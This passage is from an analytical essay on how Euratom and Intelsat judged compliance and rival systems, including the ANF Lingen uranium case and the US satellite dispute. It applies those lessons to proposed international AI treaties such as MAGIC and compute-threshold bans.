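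Article 83 gives the Commission four sanctions, in order of severity, against companies and individuals who break the inspection rules. It can issue a warning, withdraw special benefits such as financial or technical assistance, place the company under an outside administrator for up to four months, or take away some or all of its nuclear material. None of these applies to a member state. If a government breaks the treaty, the Commission or another member state can take it to the Court of Justice.

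### A forgotten pallet at Lingen

On 8 May 1990, workers at a nuclear fuel factory in Lingen, in north-west Germany, took a box of uranium pellets off a loading pallet. They left the pallet outdoors, next to the place for empty containers, and forgot it. It still held three boxes of low-enriched uranium weighing 147 kilograms in all. The factory belonged to Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH (ANF Lingen), whose parent company was in Richland, Washington.

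Three days later another employee loaded it onto a lorry with 72 empty containers bound for Richland. The uranium's containers had radiation labels, but he assumed that anything in that spot was empty, so he replaced them with labels for empty containers. The uranium travelled by road to Luxembourg, by cargo plane to Seattle and by road to Richland, where staff found it on 15 May in a routine radiation check. ANF Lingen told the Commission the next day.

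The Commission took eleven weeks to reach a finding. It exchanged letters with the company, held a hearing in Brussels on 13 July and ruled on 1 August. According to the *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990), nobody had removed any material from the boxes, and the annual stocktake showed a gap of only about 0.1% between the plant's books and its stock. The Commission accepted that the company had not meant to divert anything, but it found three breaches. ANF Lingen had given no advance notice of an export, had not recorded the change in its inventory, and had not kept proper operating records of the quantity and composition of its material.

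The duty to give notice came from a rule written for this one factory. Under the general regulation, a company had to announce an export only if it exceeded one "effective kilogram". For enriched uranium, this unit is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so that material closer to bomb grade counts for much more. One of the Lingen boxes held 49.84 kg enriched to 2.7% and the other two held 97.15 kg enriched to 3.95%, which gives

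49.84 × 0.027² + 97.15 × 0.0395² ≈ 0.19 effective kilograms.

This is less than a fifth of the general limit. But the rules the Commission set specifically for ANF Lingen in 1985 required notice of smaller exports too, so nobody had to argue in 1990 about whether the quantity was large enough to matter.

The Commission considered quantity again when it chose the sanction, but its reasoning there is less convincing. It called the amount significant and said that the uranium could very easily be enriched further. The boxes contained about 5 kg of uranium-235, while the IAEA's benchmark for low-enriched uranium, the amount from which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb, is 75 kg. The Commission argued more convincingly that it could not do its job of ruling out diversion if a company did not know where its uranium was. It blamed a series of negligent acts, made possible mainly by the lack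 of any back-up check. It thought a warning too mild, so it placed ANF Lingen under administration for four months. The administrators could see every document and give any instruction to managers or staff, but only on matters of safeguards, the system for accounting for nuclear material.

Germany had no vote on the Commission's finding that a German company had broken the rules, whereas governments voted on the IAEA's ruling on Iran. The Commission's members come from the member states but must act independently of them. They did need the German government's agreement on who the administrators would be, and a hostile government could have used that to delay the sanction, though not the finding. In this case, the two sides agreed on the names on 20 August, five days late.

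The episode reflects less well on the Community's inspectors, because the parent company's staff found the uranium. The annual stocktake would probably have revealed the loss, but it closed on 4 July, nearly eight weeks after the lorry left, and by then a thief could have taken the boxes anywhere.

### How the Court reviewed the finding

ANF Lingen appealed to the Court of Justice on 6 October. Under Article 83 an appeal suspends the sanction unless the Court orders otherwise, so a company could avoid much of a four-month administration by appealing. The Commission asked for immediate enforcement in November and got it on 7 December, two weeks before the administrators' term ended.

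In its order in *Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* (1990), the European Court of Justice gave the company credit for its record. ANF Lingen had received more than 350 consignments of uranium from Richland since 1979 and had returned the empty containers each time without a similar mistake. But the Court also noted that the company had learned of the export from others and had not noticed that any uranium was missing. By the time of the order, the company had told the Court that it did not object to the administrators finishing their work, so the Court was not dealing with a defiant operator.

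The full judgment followed on 21 January 1993, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 52* (1993) summarises it. ANF Lingen argued that a simple error could not be a serious violation. The Court answered that the rules against diversion were fundamental to Euratom's work and that any failure to observe them was serious. The company also objected that the breach had ended and it had corrected its procedures before the Commission acted. The Court found nothing in Article 83 that limited sanctions to continuing breaches.

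The company's most reasonable argument was that the penalty was disproportionate, because the Commission could have sent inspectors instead and the administrators, thanks to the company's cooperation, had only made some recommendations. The Court replied that inspectors could check the accounts, but administrators could impose changes against the management's will. It added that nobody had shown that the Commission would have been satisfied with the company's own improvements without the sanction. This is a heavy burden, since a company can hardly prove what would have happened without the penalty. The judgment also came 25 months after the administrators had left, so even a victory that cleared ANF Lingen's name could not have undone the sanction.

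The two sides agreed on the facts throughout, so the Court had to decide only what those facts meant in law. A company or government that denied running a forbidden operation would have been a much harder test.

### France and the Supply Agency

The closest case to this was Commission v France, which concerned the Supply Agency's exclusive right. The treaty's supply rules were meant to be partly experimental. Under Article 76, the Council, where the member governments vote, was to confirm the rules or adopt new ones after seven years. The seven years ended on 31 December 1964, and the Council had done neither. France concluded that the rules had lapsed and stopped sending the Commission the annual reports on uranium mining and reserves that the rules required.

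By April 1969 the Commission had learned that France's state atomic agency was signing its own contracts. According to the European Court of Justice's *Case 7/71* (1971), the French agency had bought 3,555 kg of slightly enriched uranium from Kahl in Germany, plutonium from Canada and another 116 kg of plutonium from the Italian electricity company ENEL. It had also supplied about 2,000 kg of enriched uranium to Italy's nuclear research body. The Supply Agency had taken no part in these deals. France did not deny them, so the Court again only had to decide the law.

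France's defence had some merit. Its lawyers argued that the Council's failure to act had left member states in an ambiguous position through no fault of their own, and that the Commission should have sued the Council. They also said that ignoring the Agency did no harm, because the other members had always applied its rules only as a formality. The Commission conceded that the Council's delay was not a correct application of the treaty. But it maintained that the old rules stayed in force provisionally until the Council replaced them, and accused France of taking the law into its own hands.

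On 14 December 1971 the Court ruled against France. The judges held that member states had given the Community real powers for an unlimited time and could take them back only under an express provision of the treaty. They also held that legal uncertainty did not excuse a breach, and that the Commission did not have to show harm to another member. The presiding judge, Robert Lecourt, was French but did not represent France. Under Baruch's plan, France would have had a veto in the Security Council unless his demand to abolish the veto had succeeded.

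The ruling still came nearly seven years after France had stopped applying the rules, and the Commission had waited more than four of those years before formally challenging the contracts. The Court could declare the breach but had no power to punish it, since it could not fine member states until the Maastricht Treaty took effect in 1993. The treaty obliged France to comply, and France had a great deal to lose in its wider dealings with its neighbours if it defied their common court.

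France was also largely correct that the exclusive right had become a formality. From 1960 the Agency allowed users to negotiate with suppliers themselves and send it the finished contract to sign. The monopoly became a power to refuse a deal or attach conditions to it. In January 1994, for example, the Agency signed a contract between the German nuclear operator Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems and British Nuclear Fuels on condition that none of the uranium came from the former Soviet republics in the Commonwealth of Independent States. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21 February 1994* (1994) records that the operator had already complained about the Agency's "failure to act" on the contract.

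Anyone affected by the Agency's decisions can refer them to the Commission, which must answer within a month. A Portuguese uranium company, ENU, did so, got no decision and sued. On 16 February 1993, less than four weeks after the Lingen judgment, the Court found that the Commission had breached the treaty. The ruling obliged the Commission to decide but did not tell it what to decide, and in its decision the Commission insisted that the Agency's option and exclusive right had "never been repealed". Still, a private company had obtained a finding against the body that supervises the monopoly, in a court that body did not control, and neither version of the 1946 plan gave anyone a way to do that.

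### Allies with a common court

Euratom's founders were all in NATO, and by 1958 they were also building a common market, so they had little reason to fear that a neighbour's civilian reactors were cover for an attack on them. The disputes that reached the Court were mostly mild. *Euratom, the European Court of Justice, and the Limits of Nuclear Integration*, an article on later case law, describes most cases in recent decades as unspectacular actions against member states over particular directives. The scarcity of serious disputes may mean that members generally complied, or that the Commission seldom brought cases it might lose.

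The inspectors also had an easier job than inspectors looking for an unauthorised AI project would have. They worked mainly at plants that operators had declared to them, and an operator such as ANF Lingen had a national licence, a known address and about 200 employees. Weighing the stock can reveal that uranium is missing, but a stocktake would not reveal that an employee had copied model weights, because the originals would still be there. Inspectors could count an AI institution's chips much as they count fuel rods, but they would need reliable logs to find out what the chips had computed.

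Euratom's legal order is the hardest part to copy. ANF Lingen had to accept its administrators because German authorities, which answered to courts that recognised the Court of Justice, would have enforced the sanction. The United States and China share no such court, and neither has shown any interest in a court that could order it to admit inspectors or annul its contracts. Members can also leave, as Britain did in January 2020 when it left the European Union. Euratom's safeguards applied there until the transition period ended on 31 December 2020, and since then Britain's own regulator has inspected its civilian nuclear plants, alongside the IAEA.

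## Intelsat: how members of a satellite monopoly ruled on rival systems

Unlike Euratom's members, who answered to a court, the members of Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, answered mostly to one another. When a member wanted satellites that might compete with the common system, the others met and voted on the plan. The United States was Intelsat's main founder and hosted its headquarters in Washington, but in 1984 it became the member whose plans most threatened the system.

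### One system for the whole world

In 1962 the US Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company to own and run the American part of an international satellite system. According to *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?* (Schwartz, 1986), the government hoped to share the cost with other rich countries and to draw poorer ones away from a Soviet system that it feared. American officials also regarded satellite communication as a natural monopoly, a business in which one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several.

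Fourteen states signed Intelsat's interim arrangements on 20 August 1964. The talks had faltered because the Europeans wanted each country to be free to set up another system if its national interest required one. The negotiators endorsed a single system in the preamble and left the question of rival systems open for new talks after five years. They also agreed orally that members would use only Intelsat's satellites in the meantime, which was the strictest ban on rivals that Intelsat ever had.

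Advances in satellite technology soon made a single system less necessary. Until 1965 it seemed the system might need 20 to 50 satellites in low orbits, which only a worldwide partnership could have paid for and coordinated. That year Intelsat's Early Bird satellite worked successfully in geosynchronous orbit, 22,300 miles above the equator, where a satellite appears to stand still from the ground. Three such satellites could cover the globe, so a group of neighbouring countries could now consider running its own system. The United States further weakened its own case for a single system by proposing separate satellites for its domestic traffic.

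Intelsat had 68 members when talks on permanent terms opened in 1969. The United States asked them to promise not to establish, join or use any other satellite system for international public traffic. France led the countries that refused. They complained that too few of Intelsat's contracts went to firms outside the United States, and they feared losing control of their own communications. The compromise let members set up separate systems if the membership judged that these would not harm Intelsat economically.

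Delegates then argued over how much harm should count. According to Hadar's 1991 law thesis at McGill University, *Coordination of a Separate Communications Satellite System Under the INTELSAT Agreements*, the United States wanted no qualifying adjective. Many other governments wanted "substantial". New Zealand suggested "significant", which the delegates adopted but did not define.

Intelsat's definitive agreement (1971) took effect in February 1973. The aim in its preamble was still a single global commercial satellite system, although Article XIV now set out how members could establish separate systems. By the time the members privatised Intelsat in 2001, it had been competing with private satellites and fibre-optic cables for more than a decade.

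### Consulting before a launch

Article XIV sets different rules for separate satellites depending on their use. A member planning satellites for its domestic telephone and television traffic must consult Intelsat's Board of Governors, which considers only whether the signals would interfere with Intelsat's. Plans for specialised services, such as weather observation, go to the Assembly of Parties, which includes every member government, but interference is again the only test. Satellites that serve solely national security purposes are exempt, much as military material is under Euratom. The American Defense Department had a sophisticated network of its own and was also Intelsat's largest American user.

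Article XIV(d) sets a stricter procedure for international public traffic, meaning calls, broadcasts and data passing between countries. Before a member establishes, acquires or uses separate satellites, it must give Intelsat all the relevant information and consult the Assembly through the Board. The duty also covers anyone within the member's jurisdiction, so a government must bring its private companies' plans to Intelsat.

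In practice the director general, who headed the permanent staff, estimated the effects of the new system, and the Board gave its advice. The Assembly then made findings on interference, significant economic harm, and whether the new system would hinder direct links between members through Intelsat. Japan had proposed the test about links to stop rival systems from cutting their users off from Intelsat. The Assembly had six months to issue its findings, which took the form of recommendations.

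The six months began only when Intelsat had the information it required, so asking for more could postpone the deadline. The proposing country also had to prove that its satellites would do no significant harm. Some of those assessing the evidence had a stake in the outcome. COMSAT, which held the American share of Intelsat, was also its management contractor in the 1970s, and its duties included analysing the technical effects of proposed rival systems. Hadar concedes that the arrangement seems to conflict with the principle that nobody should judge their own case, and attributes it to the members' wish to cooperate.

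Each governor on the Board represented a large investor or a group of smaller ones, and had votes in proportion to their investment. An investor's share generally matched its share of Intelsat's traffic. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, a cap that the drafters presumably wrote with the United States in mind. Without unanimity, a substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their shares. A governor with 40% of the votes could therefore prevent a two-thirds majority, but needed three other governors to join it to block a decision by the rest.

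Each country had one vote in the Assembly, and substantive decisions required a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. The Intelsat agreement did not bar a country from voting on its own satellites.

The economic test was the hardest to apply. Under procedures the Board adopted in the 1970s, Intelsat compared its projected costs and charges with and without the rival. It also considered how much more capital the other members would have to contribute, since their shares would rise if one member's traffic moved away. Intelsat charged all users the same price for the same type of service on both busy and quiet routes. A rival that took only the busy Atlantic traffic might therefore leave poorer countries paying more, though experts disputed whether the busy routes subsidised the quiet ones.

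The agreement protected Intelsat's existing and planned satellites from interference. Hadar points out that it let the Board decide what counted as planned, so the Board could extend this protection by planning more satellites.

### What counted as a breach

An adverse finding under Article XIV(d) was a forecast that a system would do harm, not a finding on compliance, and the member could still go ahead. Schwartz reports that Intelsat, the American government and the American companies that wanted to launch satellites all accepted that the Assembly's recommendations were not binding. Intelsat maintained only that a member had to consider them in good faith and explain any decision not to follow them.

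A member could break Article XIV by mishandling the consultation. According to an August 1984 memorandum by Intelsat's director general, which Hadar quotes, a member might never start the procedure, start it so late that it could hardly follow the advice, or withdraw partway through. A complete failure to consult is easy to prove, but lateness is harder because the agreement doesn't say when consultation must start. The director general thought that a country building a new system should consult by the time it was preparing its request for bids from manufacturers.

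Hadar expresses the time needed as X + Y + 6 months, where X covers informal talks and gathering information, and Y is the time it takes to build the recommendations into the design. Nobody could say in advance how long X or Y would be, so it was unclear when a member that kept delaying had broken the agreement.

Under Article XVI(b), if a member appeared to have failed to comply with any obligation, the Assembly could treat it as having withdrawn. It first had to consider the member's response and find that the failure had occurred. With all 109 members of the mid-1980s present and voting, expelling a country would have taken 73 votes, so 37 votes against could have blocked it. Forethought's draft AI treaty, which takes Intelsat as a model, would decide breaches by weighted vote instead.

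The agreement was more lenient toward the telecommunications companies and agencies that governments could designate as investors. The Board had to give an investor that broke a rule three months to fix the breach before suspending its rights, and only a vote of all the investors could expel it. Investors that owed capital contributions had their rights suspended automatically after three months, presumably because a missed payment is hard to dispute.

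Expulsion was a poor remedy against a member with its own satellites. Once the Assembly treated a country as withdrawn, the agreement no longer applied to it, apart from its share of commitments already made, so it could launch satellites without consulting Intelsat. An AI monopoly that expelled a member for running a secret programme would have the same problem, unless its treaty kept former members bound by the ban on outside development.

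### Arbitration, and a case against Intelsat itself

Article XVIII of the Intelsat agreement sent legal disputes about the agreement to arbitration if the two sides could not settle them within a reasonable time. It covered disputes between governments and between a government and Intelsat, so a member could bring a case against the institution. The complainant named one arbitrator, and the other side had 60 days to name another. Those two then had 30 days to choose a president from a standing panel of eleven legal experts. If either deadline was missed, the panel's chairman made the appointment. If a government stayed away, the tribunal could still rule after checking that the claim was well founded.

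A tribunal's decision normally bound only the two sides. But in a case involving Intelsat, the tribunal could void a decision by one of Intelsat's organs for going beyond the agreement, and that ruling bound every member. A country that believed the Assembly had expelled it unlawfully could have asked a tribunal to annul the vote.

The tribunal was not wholly independent of Intelsat, because the Assembly chose the eleven experts from names that governments put forward. It would have found it easier to judge whether the Assembly had followed its own procedure than whether a forecast loss of traffic was "significant". Private companies could bring a case only if a government had designated them as its investor. Any other would-be competitor had to persuade its government to act, whereas the uranium company ENU could sue the European Commission directly.

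### The rulings on rival systems

According to Schwartz, Intelsat had considered six separate international systems by 1984 and had found each time that the new system would not cause significant economic harm. The earliest was Marisat, an American system that served ships, which Intelsat cleared in 1974 and again in 1982. The table lists the main later cases, including the use of domestic satellites across a border. The reasons shown come mostly from the Board's advice.

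| System | Who proposed it | When Intelsat considered it | Why it expected no significant economic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Communications Satellites (Eutelsat) | 22 countries | 1979, with expansions in 1980 and 1982 | Distances were short and land networks already existed; later business services might develop a market that Intelsat could enter |
| Palapa | Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand | 1979 and 1980 | For one of the two networks, technical obstacles made it unlikely that the traffic would have used Intelsat |
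| Arabsat | The Arab League states | 1980 | The traffic would otherwise have gone over land |
| Intersputnik, the Soviet system | Algeria, as a user | 1980 | One member's use would do little harm |
| Domestic satellites carrying traffic between the United States and Canada | The United States and Canada | 1982 | Sending the traffic through Intelsat would have been uneconomic for customers |

The Board repeatedly asked what would have happened to the traffic without the rival system. If it would have travelled by land, or not at all, Intelsat lost nothing by letting the system go ahead. The test is reasonable but depends on a forecast, and the countries that proposed the systems supplied much of the information for that forecast.

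Intelsat also considered systems one at a time. In Algeria's case, it warned that the potential harm would "not be insignificant" if members in general let another system carry their traffic with non-member countries. Intelsat's rules bound only its members, so the Soviet Union, then a non-member, could run Intersputnik without Intelsat's approval. The members had a say only because Algeria, a member, wanted to use it.

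Some members may also have had their own reasons to be lenient. By 1980 the Europeans, the Arab states and five South-East Asian countries all had systems that would need further approvals as they grew, and a strict ruling against another system could later have been used against theirs.

Intelsat was firmer about interference. Indonesia reported that its first Palapa satellites, planned for domestic use, would satisfy the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies. Intelsat still expected unacceptable interference. Indonesia cooperated, and in 1977 Intelsat adopted criteria stricter than the ITU's. Hadar reports that members generally met Intelsat's technical conditions. They had a strong reason to, since interference would have spoiled their own signals as well as Intelsat's.

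A dispute over the Franco-German satellite Symphonie concerned whether experimental satellites counted as rivals. The Board decided that they did not need formal consultation, although it expected members to coordinate them voluntarily. If an experimental satellite later carried commercial traffic, the full procedure would apply. An AI treaty that exempted research would need a similar rule for research models that someone later puts to use.

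Hadar counts only one adverse finding on economic harm up to 1991, against Orion, an American company that planned a satellite to serve the Atlantic. By that count, PanAmSat, another American company, had received none. The finding against Orion was only a recommendation, and the Intelsat agreement had no penalty for ignoring it.

### Washington lets competitors in

In March 1983, Orion applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator, for a licence. International Satellite Inc. (ISI), RCA American Communications, Cygnus and PanAmSat followed over the next 15 months. PanAmSat wanted mainly to connect the United States with Latin America, and the others planned transatlantic services. The companies meant to offer businesses capacity for video and data, which customers could receive with small, inexpensive dishes.

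Until 1984 the United States allowed only limited exceptions to the single system. In 1981 the State Department accepted that American domestic satellites could carry traffic abroad if Intelsat could not provide the service or using it would clearly be uneconomical or impractical. On 28 November 1984 President Ronald Reagan determined that the national interest required separate international systems. The 1962 act had reserved the right to create additional systems on that ground.

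The secretaries of state and commerce limited the newcomers to customised services in a letter to the FCC the same day. The newcomers could not carry traffic from the public telephone network and similar public networks, which supplied over 80% of Intelsat's traffic. The FCC gave the five systems conditional approval on 25 July 1985.

COMSAT, an American company, defended Intelsat's monopoly against its own government's move to open the market. It petitioned the FCC to reject its competitors' applications, although under the usual procedure it would also have submitted their plans to Intelsat.

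Delegates negotiating the definitive agreement had thought that members' investments in Intelsat would be enough to keep them from joining rival systems that threatened it. This reasoning held for COMSAT, which had money in Intelsat, but not for Orion or PanAmSat, and the American government sided with those two companies.

### Whether the United States broke the agreement

All sides agreed that the new satellites must not interfere with Intelsat's, but the lawyers argued over economic harm. Orion and Cygnus claimed that the economic test did not apply to them because selling or leasing capacity privately to selected customers was not a "public" service. The State Department's legal adviser rejected this argument. The Intelsat agreement also counts against it, because its definition of public services expressly includes leased circuits.

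ISI, RCA and PanAmSat argued that they would pass the economic test. ISI estimated that it would take just over 3% of Intelsat's traffic over five to seven years, while the market grew by about 16% a year. COMSAT replied that Intelsat's growth had slowed sharply, and that the capacity of the new satellites mattered more than their owners' forecasts. The American proposals together would almost triple the capacity on Intelsat's transatlantic routes. Much of the disagreement was over whether to judge each system alone, as Intelsat had mostly done before, or to judge them together.

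The administration relied on its restriction on public traffic. COMSAT argued that the restriction was unenforceable because a company's own switchboard could connect an ordinary local call to a private satellite. Schwartz found the administration's argument "perhaps the least defensible" of those offered and called its report "a strained attempt to justify a unilateral U.S. decision".

Even if the new systems were likely to harm Intelsat, the United States was not necessarily in breach. The argument for a breach relies on Article XIV(a), which requires members to act consistently with the preamble. Schwartz reads this as a duty to support the single system. Intelsat's director general, Richard Colino, suggested that the article might forbid acts that would defeat the agreement's purpose.

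The case against a breach seems stronger. Article XIV(d) explains how a member may set up a separate international system, which would be pointless if the preamble forbade one. The United States could also cite its own assurances from 1970. When France objected to the word "single" in the preamble, American negotiators replied that it referred to the existence of only one global system and was not meant to change members' rights and obligations.

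Intelsat had a better complaint about timing, because a government that consults after making up its mind is close to consulting too late. Before the Assembly had ruled on any of the five systems, the president declared that the national interest required rivals to Intelsat. The American government had also said in 1981 that an adverse finding would not bind it if it had met its obligations in good faith. But the FCC's approvals were conditional and none of the five systems was yet in orbit, so a tribunal would probably have accepted that there was still time to consult.

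Schwartz thought the Assembly was unlikely to expel the United States, because doing so would disrupt world communications and destroy Intelsat. He proposed that the FCC require a minimum volume of American traffic to stay with Intelsat and let the newcomers compete for the rest.

### Judging satellites and judging training runs

Intelsat could find its rivals without inspectors. A geosynchronous satellite stays in one place in the sky, and its operator has to coordinate its position and frequencies through the ITU. An international service also needs the cooperation of the telecommunications authority at the other end, so a secret commercial satellite would have made little sense. A government, however, might have good reason to keep a training run secret, so an AI institution that copied Intelsat's procedure for judging rivals would also need a way to find them.

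Intelsat's members could also deliberate for six months with little harm, because satellites take years to plan and build. A training run that crossed the threshold in Forethought's draft could finish before an Assembly on Intelsat's timetable reached a finding.

Wrong decisions were also less dangerous for Intelsat's members than they might be for members of an AI monopoly. A rival satellite system does gradual, measurable damage by taking traffic. Intelsat could limit that damage by approving a system for a fixed period, as it did with the European one, and Schwartz's guaranteed minimum would have compensated for it. If an unauthorised AI system could cause a catastrophe, approving it for a trial period would be reckless, and no guaranteed income would make up for the damage. Members of an AI monopoly might therefore vote more strictly on a rival laboratory than Intelsat's members did on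 Arabsat, so Intelsat's lenient record is weak evidence of how they would vote.

The American reversal is a closer parallel. The United States had pressed hardest for a single system, but it changed its view of the national interest when its own companies asked for licences, and the other members could not expel it without doing themselves too much harm. Expelling the United States from Forethought's project could likewise deprive the other members of half their computing.

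## MAGIC and A Narrow Path: a sole laboratory, then a laboratory with a regulator and a tribunal

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed giving one laboratory the sole legal right to develop advanced AI, with a worldwide moratorium on such work everywhere else. MAGIC's members would not be able to vote to allow a rival, whereas Intelsat's members could and nearly always did. Andrea Miotti went on to found ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. In 2024 ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a longer plan that added a regulator and a tribunal to the laboratory.

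### One facility and a ban that cloud providers enforce

Hausenloy and colleagues objected to proposals to audit an AI system after a company had built it. A system might improve quickly during training, so they wanted overseers who could watch the work constantly and stop it at the first sign of a dangerous capability. They thought this was possible only if all the work happened in one place. The site would be in a politically neutral place such as Singapore, and its specialised hardware would have no connection to the internet.

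Everywhere else, training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Each signatory would order the cloud providers on its territory, which rent out computing power, to prevent larger runs. Hausenloy and colleagues thought governments would need no new domestic monitoring, because providers already track the size of training runs for business reasons.

That is optimistic. A provider knows from its billing records how many chip-hours a customer has bought, but 700,000 chip-hours could have gone into one large model or several hundred small ones. A customer could also split a project between three providers, none of which would see a run above the limit. And some of the biggest cloud companies, including Google, train frontier models in their own data centres, so they would have to enforce the ban on themselves.

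In the longer term, the members would also monitor the chips, perhaps through a directory of who owns them. They would refuse to export AI chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to countries outside the treaty and to "non-compliant signatory countries".

### Who declares a signatory non-compliant

That phrase presupposes a compliance finding, but Hausenloy and colleagues don't say who would make it. They make the signatories responsible for "mutual verification" and compare it to proposals for an IAEA for AI, which might inspect hardware or test finished models. Inspections and tests would collect facts, but someone would still have to decide whether those facts show a breach. They also mention a monitoring agency, but its job would be to check that developers follow the best safety techniques.

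If each member judged for itself, the United States could cut off China's chips based on a satellite photograph and call that enforcement, and China could call it a breach of the treaty. MAGIC has neither a vote nor a court to give the accused country a hearing. Cutting off chips would also hurt some members much more than others. A country that imports its AI chips could lose most of its supply. The United States designs most of the world's advanced chips, so the other members could do little to it unless Taiwan, which manufactures them, joined in.

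Hausenloy and colleagues left out a judge deliberately. They state in their abstract that they do not address the "specific legislative strategies and rules needed to enforce a ban". Anyone who turned MAGIC into a treaty would therefore have to write nearly all of the rules on compliance from scratch. Miotti (2023) went a little further in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft from the following month. He proposed a ban above an agreed amount of computation, but left the agency that would enforce it to later negotiations.

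The conclusion of *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* suggests that the ban might begin with national moratoria in the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced development. These moratoria would become the basis for a treaty. Before the treaty, a government that ignored its own moratorium would anger the others but would not break any international rule.

### Prison for staff, and no rule for the laboratory

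Hausenloy and colleagues were much more specific about MAGIC's employees. Scientists would do compartmentalized work, pass strict background checks and accept monitoring of their private lives. They would sign secrecy agreements, with prison as the penalty for breaking them, and promise not to work on similar projects after they left.

These rules specify the offence and the offender but not the court, which would presumably belong to the host state. If MAGIC were in Singapore and a Chinese or American researcher took its methods home, the Singaporean authorities would have to ask for his return from a government that might want to keep him.

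Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project to show that a large project can keep secrets. They write that the American military kept it hidden from 1942 to 1946 although about 130,000 people worked on it. The example is a poor one because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. He confessed only in January 1950, after the first Soviet test. The project stayed hidden from the public but not from the most important rival, and for several years nobody could make a finding about the breach.

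The proposal has no comparable provision for misconduct by MAGIC itself. The laboratory would have to build AI as safely as possible, and stop if it could not prove its models safe. If its managers accepted a doubtful proof, outsiders would struggle to find out, because the facility would be closed and its staff sworn to secrecy. An engineer who told a member government that the laboratory had skipped a test might go to prison. Miotti's draft treaty of the next month included whistleblower protections, which MAGIC would need at least as much as private companies do.

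Hausenloy and colleagues also considered a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. They saw it as a way to speed up research, but warned that it would be harder to secure and control. Another advantage, which they did not discuss, is that researchers at one laboratory could check another's claim that a model was safe.

### How many chips it takes to break the rule

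The threshold determines how many people could break the ban. Suppose that a training run uses, on average, 40% of an H100's peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP a second. Each chip then does

10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day,

and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes

10^24 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 29,000 chip-days.

A thousand chips would finish it in a month. If renting a chip cost $2 an hour, the run would cost about $1.4 million.

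Other plans set different compute thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares several, including one by Tolga Bilge that reserves everything above 10^23 FLOP for an international laboratory. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, would also prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, according to its *Summary*. ControlAI's later plan for national licensing requires a training licence from 10^25 FLOP. Forethought's threshold is 10^27 FLOP.

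| Threshold | Who proposes it | Chip-days at the threshold | Chips needed to finish in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | Bilge | 2,900 | about 100 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Hausenloy and colleagues; MIRI | 29,000 | about 1,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | ControlAI, for licensing | 290,000 | about 10,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | Forethought | 29 million | about 1 million |

Every million chips could form 1,000 clusters able to break MAGIC's rule within a month, but only one able to break Forethought's. Including its share of the server and the cooling, a chip like the H100 draws somewhat more than a kilowatt, so a 1,000-chip cluster needs little more than a megawatt, about as much as a large hospital. A million-chip cluster would need more than a gigawatt, the output of a big nuclear reactor, and no government could easily hide it.

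In 2023 the researcher Lennart Heim estimated that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could gather enough computing power to train a state-of-the-art model. Hausenloy and colleagues cite his estimate to show that there would be few actors to watch. But the estimate applied to the most advanced models of the day, and outside analysts estimated that GPT-4, released that March, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. MAGIC's threshold was about one-twentieth of that, which means that many more than 30 organisations could have crossed it.

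The more organisations that could have broken the treaty, the less a given piece of evidence proves against any one of them. Suppose that 30 organisations could carry out a forbidden run and that one of them has. A test of billing and electricity records always catches the guilty one and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent. On average it will flag 1.3 organisations, so each one flagged has about a 77% chance of being guilty. If 3,000 organisations could have done it, the same test will flag about 31, and the chance for each falls to about 3%. These numbers are invented, but the effect is general. Fewer organisations can carry out a run of 10^27 FLOP than one of 10^24, so a record that would nearly prove a breach under the higher threshold might only justify an inspection under the lower one.

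The judging body would also hear more cases, and more of them would involve people who weren't trying to race anyone. The Atomic Development Authority's planners had wanted unauthorised activity to be proof of a breach in itself. Under that rule, a threshold of 10^24 FLOP might mainly catch universities and start-ups that had miscounted their compute.

A high threshold has the opposite fault. It leaves few suspects and makes their work easy to see, but it permits large training runs. Under Forethought's draft, a developer could lawfully train a model with 9 × 10^26 FLOP, 900 times MAGIC's limit.

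### Better algorithms and a falling threshold

Hausenloy and colleagues knew that better algorithms would weaken a fixed threshold. They called computation an effective basis for control in the short term and proposed that MAGIC lower its threshold over time.

If, for illustration, the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of 27 between October 2023 and October 2026. A run of 10^24 FLOP in 2026 would then match one of 2.7 × 10^25 in 2023, slightly more than GPT-4 is thought to have taken. The threshold that Hausenloy and colleagues chose to keep AI at or below about GPT-4's level would now allow anyone with a thousand chips to train a model as capable as GPT-4 in a month.

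To be as strict in 2026 as it was in 2023, the threshold would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. By the same arithmetic, that is 1,100 chip-days, or 36 chips for a month, at a rental cost of about $50,000. Lowering the threshold that far would increase the number of possible violators from perhaps a few thousand to more than anyone could list.

Lowering the limit would also put existing models above it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's full draft, estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is already above the draft's own limit. Training it before a treaty existed was not a breach, but its weights are public, and a government could copy them and continue training. A treaty would therefore have to specify whether the FLOP already used count towards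 the limit.

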